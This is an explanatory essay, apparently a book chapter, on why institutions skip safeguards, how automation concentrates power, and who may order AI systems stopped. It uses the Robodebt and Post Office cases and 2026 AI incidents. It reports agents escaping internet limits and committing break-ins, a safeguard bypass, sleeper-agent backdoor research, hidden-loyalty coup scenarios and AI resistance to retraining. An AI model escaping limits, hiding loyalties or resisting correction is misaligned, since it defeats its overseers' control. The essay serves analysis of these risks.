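An institution that leaves out a fallback may be acting sensibly in its own interest, because much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a company £2 million, and the delay in installing it loses another £5 million. Without the safeguard, there is a 10% chance of an accident that does £100 million of harm, of which the company would pay £20 million. Skipping the safeguard saves the company £7 million and costs it £2 million on average, for a net gain of £5 million. But the average total harm is £10 million, so society as a whole loses £3 million. Installing the safeguard would be in the company's financial interest only if it had to pay more than £70 million of the harm.

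Skipping a safeguard can be justified. If the chance of an accident were below 7%, this safeguard would cost more than it saved. But the delay it causes may cost society less than it costs the company, because a rival can serve the customers in the meantime.

Making the company pay may not be enough. It may underestimate the danger, or expect to hide some accidents and never pay for them. Installing the safeguard costs £7 million in each of these cases:

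| The company's position | Loss it expects without the safeguard | Does it install the safeguard? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays £20 million per accident | £2 million | No |
| Pays £80 million per accident | £8 million | Yes |
| Pays £80 million, but thinks the chance is 5% | £4 million | No |
| Pays £80 million, but expects to hide half of all accidents | £4 million | No |

### Racing against rivals

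Competition can lead developers to cut safety even when a disaster would harm them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

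Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es to it, so it gains esε/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

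If every team knows every capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.2. A smaller lead forces the leader to take larger risks, and the lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams.

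With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a capable team that has no need to take risks.

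The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that one winner takes everything and that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, customers may prefer a safer product. The model does show why liability might not be enough, since its teams already gain nothing from a disaster and still risk one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on limits.

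### Robodebt

Competition does not explain why the Australian government and the British Post Office adopted the systems behind their worst recent scandals, because neither was trying to beat a rival.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to decide whether people had to repay welfare benefits. The software compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a person did not explain a difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year. By law, however, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

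Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly declared no income while on benefits. Averaging the earnings over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have left A$500 undeclared in every fortnight on benefits and receives a bill.

The government had matched these records before, but with a human check. According to the official inquiry's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the welfare agency sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the debts. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also left the compliance team's phone number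 off the letters to push people online.

Warnings began before the scheme did.

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The main council of welfare charities told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
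| During the scheme | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The agency corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

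The government therefore took five years to correct the problem after the lawyers' first warning, and almost three after the public outcry. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The New Daily (2026) reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives.

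Robodebt was designed the way it was to save money. The government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the inquiry called removing nearly all staff from the process critical to those savings. Officials also trusted the method too much, assuming that a difference between two records usually meant a debt. This does little to explain why the scheme continued after 2016, when newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts.

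Concealment helps to explain why the scheme lasted. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and at first left out the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed them, they produced it with an explanation that the inquiry found to be untrue. He accepted in his report that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers then cited this outside review as proof that the scheme was lawful.

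What individual people knew is less clear. The national anti-corruption commission later reinvestigated six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. According to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece critical of the result, news reports suggested that the commission had all but exonerated two of the most senior.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules might have helped more than another oversight body, because anyone could have used them to work through the student's case.

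### The Post Office Horizon system

In 1999, British Post Office branches began using Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have, and software errors sometimes made that figure too high. If a branch had less than the figure, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

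Several checks were missing. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own cases in England and Wales, so it did not have to convince an independent prosecutor. Until 2000, prosecutors there who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer worked unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

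Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, began questioning Horizon's figures in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. In 2009 Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In 2013 forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported faults, and a barrister warned the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had not told the courts about known errors. Prosecutions based on Horizon continued until 2015. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

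About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and the public inquiry found that at least 13 may have killed themselves as a result. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a 2024 law had quashed 611 convictions. Claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 were still waiting for an offer.

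Misplaced trust and concealment are hard to separate in the Post Office case. STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* quotes the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, as finding that a number of employees "knew or at the very least should have known" that the original Horizon could make errors. Someone who should have known may honestly have trusted the software. But Williams also found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", and that staff there and at Fujitsu knew about bugs in the version that replaced the original in 2010. His first volume, published in July 2025, left blame to a later one. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police were aiming to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

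The wish to save money explains Robodebt better than it explains Horizon, but the Australian government and the Post Office both profited from their systems' errors at first. Unlike the company in the earlier example, which pays £20 million towards each accident, they collected money from their victims, so a false debt or shortfall looked like a success in the accounts.

Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily. The government had expected the whole package to save far less than that. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million in compensation under a 2026 settlement. Taxpayers bear these costs, which arrived years after the decisions that caused them. Making an institution liable may do little if the people who choose to skip the safeguard expect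 to leave before the costs arrive.

### How common missing safeguards are

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by academic researchers, examined 30 widely used AI agents and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Some may have run good tests and kept the results private, but a hospital or bank choosing an agent can't compare results it hasn't seen. This weakens one of the main incentives for developers to be careful.

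Perez examined AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped about 80% of them. He had two language models from different companies code the incidents under rules he had fixed in advance. The results suggest that when a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element depended on the kind of harm. For harm to information, finances or society, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harm and for AI agents, the missing element was mostly technical.

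If this is right, an off switch would not have prevented much of the financial harm. For example, officials could have halted Robodebt on any day.

The coding is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks. Deciding what would have allowed someone to stop a system also means judging events that didn't happen, often from short news reports that may not mention, for example, that an engineer switched the system off the next morning. The broad difference between kinds of harm is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

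### AI developers in 2026

The conduct of AI developers in 2026 fits the race model in some ways. In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy on which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. This is close to the model's result that a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A defender of the change can argue that a lone pause would let less careful developers take over, which may be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others.

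In June the US government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Perez writes that the company complied under protest, because the request was based on voluntary agreements.

Later events fit the model less well. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until late August. Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, stopped its external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access, and the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

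These steps required sacrifices, and a developer that cared only about winning would have avoided most of them. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume, and most of the pauses came after an agent had already escaped. By then Congress was asking questions, which gave the companies another reason to pause. The shelved release is more encouraging because OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model.

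The companies have also begun to discuss limits that would bind both them and their rivals. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. In the race model, agreements reduce the danger, but knowledge of rivals' capabilities can increase it. Evaluators should therefore do more good by reporting whether a company's safeguards work than by revealing which company is ahead.

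### Why aviation did better

Safeguards became normal in commercial aviation despite strong competition and expensive delays. The United States began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots under a 1926 law, which much of the industry supported because fear of crashes kept customers away. Official investigators now look for the causes of serious accidents and publish their findings so that airlines can learn from each other's crashes. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must compensate the families of passengers killed in an accident, up to a set amount, even if it did nothing wrong.

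Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that an airline passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Safety oversight was only part of the reason, since better engines and radar also contributed. But because all manufacturers must pass the same certification tests, none can get ahead of its rivals by skipping one.

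The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this protection can weaken. While hurrying to match a new Airbus model, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the regulator about the software. Competition, misplaced trust and concealment all contributed to the failure, even though the industry had decades of practice at preventing them. Still, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, while Robodebt ran for almost three years after its errors became public.

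Investigation is probably the easiest part of the aviation system to copy. METR and Redwood Research published an independent account of the Hugging Face break-in within seven weeks. But they depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas crash investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and recorders. Certification is harder to copy because an aircraft design stays in service for decades, while developers replace AI models within months.

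Liability depends on people knowing that a system has harmed them. A plane crash is obvious, but someone who is sent a false debt notice may blame their own record-keeping. Post Office helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems with Horizon. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas the officials who approved Robodebt would not be sent its debt letters.

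Banks are closer to aviation than most users of AI, because regulators inspect them and US banks generally have to refund customers for unauthorised electronic transfers. In November 2026 Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening the limits on their AI agents after the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, the banks were restricting which systems agents could reach and how long they could work, and keeping passwords and activity records away from them. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* adds that banks were testing backup processes for loans and fraud detection in case they had to shut an agent down.

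No bank had suffered such an incident, so these banks were learning from other companies' accidents, as airlines do. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how many banks had made each change.

US banks were already blocking AI agents that customers bring from other companies. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises any money leaving an account. The banks were restricting these agents before anyone had settled how much of the loss they would bear if a customer's agent made a payment the customer did not intend.

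## How automated control can concentrate power

A bank that blocks its customers' AI agents protects the customers' money, but it also exercises a mild form of power over them by deciding how they may use their accounts. Automated systems can give whoever controls them much more power over other people. A leader may need fewer people to carry out an order, users may have no other supplier to turn to, or one office may take over decisions that many officials used to make.

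### What power over others means

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes the power to do things from power over people, which he defines as, at a minimum, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Its holder can help or harm people, change their options, or change what they believe and want. The Australian government did all of this through Robodebt. It took people's money, made it hard for them to speak to an official, and told them they owed debts that many did not owe.

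Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how much the holder of power can do to someone, scope is how much of that person's life the power affects, and concentration is how many people are subject to the same holder. A small degree of power can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly split between two parties, and a search company can change the vote of one person in 1,000. If those 10,000 people all switch to the same party, it wins by 20,000 votes.

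The concentration of power also depends on the checks on whoever holds it. The head of a tax office has power over millions of people, but laws, courts and the office's own staff limit how the head can use it. If software replaces the staff, the head still has power over the same number of people, but with one fewer check.

Lazar treats a system that only applies preset rules as a tool and attributes the power to the people who control it. He thinks a system may hold power itself if it has learned its own rules and works too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to control. A system that remains under control can increase the influence of a few people at the expense of the rest, whereas in gradual disempowerment nearly everyone loses influence.

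### When fewer people have to cooperate

On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers and police officers were slow to carry out their orders. Within about two and a half hours, 190 members of parliament had got inside and voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly.

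Refusal does not always stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. But the refusals alerted the public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If software that never refuses replaces 95 of them, the chance that the other five all obey is about 77%. In practice, people watch what their colleagues do, so refusals tend to come together or not at all, and a leader can replace those who refuse. Even so, a leader who needs fewer people is less likely to be refused.

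Software that sometimes refuses would not restore the lost check if all 95 replacements were copies of one model. The copies would probably all obey or all refuse, so together they would add about as much protection as one person.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check on a scale large enough for a small group to seize a country. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

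1. People who seize power illegally, or use an office to take more power than the law allows, have needed help from many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. AI may become able to do most of this work, including fighting, hacking and planning.
3. The people who control the AI could make it serve them rather than the law or the institution that uses it.
4. Existing checks rely on human staff, and institutions may not replace those checks before they replace the staff.
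5. A few people, or even one, could therefore seize power, including in an established democracy.

A small group could make AI serve its own interests in several ways. A head of government could openly order that military AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company could reserve its best model for himself and use it to plan better than his opponents and hack their systems. Or a developer could build in a hidden loyalty, so that the AI works normally and passes its tests until it has an opportunity to act for the developer. If models with a hidden loyalty help to train later models, they could pass it on.

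Researchers have shown that a model can hide a simple harmful behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden aim, and three found the aim. The team that failed could only question the model, whereas the others had access to its weights and training data. An army that buys AI as an online service would have much the same limited access as the team that failed.

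Both experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted. They do not show that anyone has built a hidden loyalty, or that one could survive for years in a system that many people use and modify.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to adopt rules against helping with a coup, enforce those rules against their own executives, and let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. They think governments should set principles for the lawful use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But if two suppliers build their products on the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could compromise both.

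The least certain premise is that AI will be able to replace the people a coup requires. Software can already replace clerks who check tax returns, but a coup also requires someone to hold buildings and arrest people, and armies still rely on soldiers for that. Davidson and colleagues write about future AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The possibility that AI systems are secretly loyal to someone else could also deter a would-be dictator. A general who replaces his troops with machines has to trust whoever built them, and he may find soldiers easier to judge.

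People are also an unreliable check on power. Most of the staff who ran Robodebt and the Post Office prosecutions did as they were told, so replacing them with software would have removed little resistance. Software that reliably refused unlawful orders might have done better.

### Dependence on a supplier

A company can gain power over people who never agreed to obey it, because they cannot manage without its product. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. This dependence grows with how much B wants what A provides, and shrinks if B can get it elsewhere. A hospital that would have to spend £3 million to replace its scheduling software may accept a price rise of nearly that much. Anyone who can give orders to the supplier shares this power.

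In June 2026 the US government showed how far such an order can reach. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Gizmodo reports that Amazon's chief executive told federal officials about it.

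At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using both models unless the department granted a licence. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg later obtained the letter, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* summarises Bloomberg's report. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

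The government gave its reasons mainly through David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown officials how to bypass the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls when the company refused. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

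In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would in effect halt all new releases of advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

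Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested its claim on eight other models, including some of its own older ones, two from OpenAI and one from a Chinese company. All eight could reproduce the one attack that Fable 5 had demonstrated. If this is right, the order did little to keep the technique from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published the evidence it relied on. Neither of Anthropic's statements addresses Sacks's claim that the company had refused to fix the fault.

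The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein notes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department could act immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since its weights never leave the company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter covered all foreign nationals, although the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries.

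The government had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was challenging the label in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted that some people suspected the government of targeting the company. That suspicion may be wrong, since officials had received a report about Fable 5 and perhaps none about its rivals. But when a government acts through a confidential letter with no published standard, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting for safety or to punish a company.

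The government restored access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to his letter, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for releasing its models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

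By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

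During those 18 days, journalists published the letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) sent Lutnick questions about this new use of export controls, and a legal technology company sued. It is hard to say how much difference these checks made, because both sides already wanted a quick settlement. No court ruled on the order before the government lifted it.

### What foreign users concluded

The withdrawal caused little immediate harm in Europe. According to IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), the models were three days old, so probably no company had built its business on them. A similar order would do more damage after years of dependence. Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports that the Danish government expects AI to free at least 50 million hours of public employees' work by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. If Denmark stopped filling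 those jobs and then lost access to the AI, it would be short about 30,000 full-time workers.

European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like these and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers, but a credible trade threat might have made the government hesitate.

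Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argued that Europe needs several suppliers of its own. This is sensible, since a single European supplier and the government that regulated it would also have power over users. In India, which had also lost access, the order prompted proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and calls to adopt open-source models, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

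The European Commission acknowledged in July that companies outside the EU develop most of the leading AI, and that opaque decisions often determine who can use it. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) questions whether Europe can build alternatives fast enough. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that many European companies continue to choose American services for their scale, performance and speed to market. These choices may serve each company's interests, but together they leave Europe with fewer alternatives, which increases the power of the American suppliers and the US government.

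### Decisions that move to the centre

Automation can also concentrate power inside a public body, even one with no outside supplier. In 2002 the Dutch researchers Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how software had replaced officials in deciding nearly all cases at the agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. The officials' discretion had passed to the people who designed the software and turned the law into code.

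In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that courts, universities and the press can adapt because the people in them have expertise, discuss their decisions and answer for them. They argue that AI systems erode that expertise, cut discussion short and isolate people from one another. In their view, these effects follow from how the systems work, so they can occur even when an institution adopts AI with good intentions.

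Automated control can concentrate power by leaving fewer people in a position to object. In a benefits office where 50 caseworkers apply a rule about income, a few might notice that the rule treats seasonal workers unfairly, compare cases and persuade their manager to ask for a change. If a model decides the cases instead, each decision may follow the rule accurately, but nobody sees enough cases to notice the problem. The official who sets the model's instructions therefore has more power than the old manager had.

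Hartzog and Silbey overstate their case when they call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions. An institution can choose how to use a model. A court that lets a model draft its judgments may lose some of its expertise, but a tenant who uses the same model to prepare an appeal can hold the court to its own rules. The direct evidence of lost skill is also mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show. Institutions can also damage themselves without AI. Robodebt, for example, used simple arithmetic, and officials had plenty of chances to discuss it.

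Automation sometimes protects people from officials. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the government introduced payment cards that required a fingerprint check before recipients could collect wages and pensions. In a randomised trial across areas with 19 million people, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that the cards sped up payments from a public employment scheme and reduced theft from it. But in their later trial in another state, Jharkhand, stricter identity checks for food rations did not reduce theft on average, and they cut benefits by about a tenth for people who had not registered an ID.

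The successful cards made it harder for village officials to steal wages, but no harder for a minister to change who qualified for them. Automation constrains powerful people only if those who set its rules must also follow rules they cannot change.

### Whether existing checks are enough

Rival developers make it harder for one company to dominate its users. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could switch to a competitor or to one of Anthropic's older models. Lazar adds that language models could give professional expertise to people who cannot afford it, which would spread the ability to act more widely. But a government can put pressure on all the companies in its territory, as OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 shows. Models that anyone can download offer more protection because no supplier can take them back, but this also means nobody can halt them all if they turn out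 to be dangerous. Hein also warns against counting on companies to keep releasing them.

A government with a large data centre could run a million copies of a model, whereas a citizen with one computer might run only a few, so having the same model does not make them equally powerful.

Courts, armies and voters can still check those in power, and in South Korea they stopped a president. But courts need other people to carry out their rulings, and an army is a check only while its soldiers can refuse orders. Voters have many concerns besides the misuse of software. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with software that scored the risk of each claim. The prime minister's party came first in the election two months later.

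People have worried about computers and central power before. In the mid-1960s, American officials proposed a national data centre to combine the records of many federal agencies. Members of Congress feared for citizens' privacy and blocked it. Agencies computerised their records anyway, and American democracy survived, as did democracies with far more centralised records, such as Sweden. This is good evidence that storing a lot of information about citizens on computers does not by itself destroy a democracy. However, many of these countries also passed privacy laws in the 1970s.

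In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and still relied on a large network of informers. Lazar points out that automated surveillance needs far less labour. A government that can analyse every message without hiring people to do it no longer has to worry that those people will lose faith in it.

Better evidence would come from following particular institutions as they automate.

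| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders need fewer people to cooperate | Police or military systems obey one office, and no outsider sees the records | In independent tests, the systems refuse unlawful orders even from senior users |
| Suppliers gain power over users | Users accept worse terms because they cannot leave | Users switch suppliers within days at little cost |
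| Public bodies centralise decisions | After automating, they take longer to correct wrong rules than similar bodies that did not | They correct wrong rules as quickly as before, and staff still propose changes |

### The off switch as a source of power

An off switch gives its holder the kind of power Lazar describes, because the holder can take away other people's options. A health minister who can halt the AI in every hospital may be able to make a hospital's managers comply with an unrelated demand by threatening to use the switch. The minister needs the switch in case the AI becomes dangerous, but hospitals need protection against its misuse.

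Another protection is to build systems that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, as a human official might. But unlawful orders are rare, so most of the orders such a system refuses could be lawful. Officials will reasonably demand a way to override it, and a leader planning a coup would want to control that override.

An AI can refuse an order, such as one to help arrest opposition politicians, and still let people switch it off. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Under it, the models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, but should not deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee them. A leader who switches off such a system loses its help and has to find people or other software to carry out the order.

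Retraining complicates the design of an AI that refuses unlawful orders. If the AI accepts any change its controllers make, a leader can have it retrained to obey and then repeat the order. If it resists retraining, it may stop that leader, but it may also stop an engineer from correcting it when it refuses lawful orders or misunderstands the law. The AI cannot reliably tell these cases apart, because the leader can also claim to be correcting an error.

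Changes to what the AI refuses to do could require approval from several independent bodies. This would make abuse harder but would also delay honest corrections, such as fixing an AI that wrongly withholds emergency payments after a flood.

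## Who may order a stop, and what the law provides

Requiring several bodies to agree can delay an urgent stop or an honest correction. Lawmakers writing rules for stopping AI systems have to weigh that delay against the danger of leaving the decision to one person.

Such a law matters because most stops so far have come from institutions rather than built-in switches. Perez found 241 stops among the AI incidents he examined. Companies and other private bodies stopped 76 of the systems, government agencies 58, and courts 41. Infrastructure providers cut off another 34, and real-time technical controls stopped the remaining 32.

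### Five questions for a stopping rule

Perez argues that any rule for stopping a system has to answer four questions:

1. What can be halted, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may order the halt?
3. What evidence justifies it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. By contrast, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Labor Secretary has to ask a court to do it.

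Perez finds that AI laws neglect what happens after a stop, so a fifth question is when the system may resume and who decides. Without an answer, a company could restart a dangerous agent a minute after halting it, or a government could keep a harmless service switched off indefinitely.

### Dividing authority among three officials

Suppose three officials each judge independently whether to stop a system. Each wrongly orders a stop in 5% of the cases where the system is harmless, and fails to order one in 10% of the cases where it is dangerous. The group's error rates depend on how many officials must agree to order a stop.

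| Who must order the stop | Harmless system stopped | Dangerous system not stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official, acting alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| All three | About 0.01% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

As with the three locks on a nuclear weapon, requiring two of three officials to agree is better on both counts than relying on one. A wrongful stop then happens only if exactly two officials make the same mistake (a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95) or all three do (0.05³), for a total of about 0.7%.

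If all three officials follow the same minister's instructions, they repeat the minister's mistakes. The error rates then return to 5% and 10% if the minister is as fallible as a single official. Relying on the same information has a similar but weaker effect. If the officials all adopt the conclusion of one equally fallible report in half of cases and judge independently in the rest, the two-of-three rule produces wrongful stops 2.9% of the time and misses 6.4% of dangerous systems. It would help if one official relied on the developer's logs, another on records from affected customers, and the third on an outside auditor's tests.

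Finding a second official also takes time. A law could let any one of the three officials pause a system for an hour, but require two to agree before the pause continues. Only 0.1% of dangerous systems would then never be paused, and 0.7% of harmless ones would be paused for more than an hour. However, 14% of harmless systems would be paused for at least an hour, so the rule is acceptable only for systems that can safely pause.

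### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

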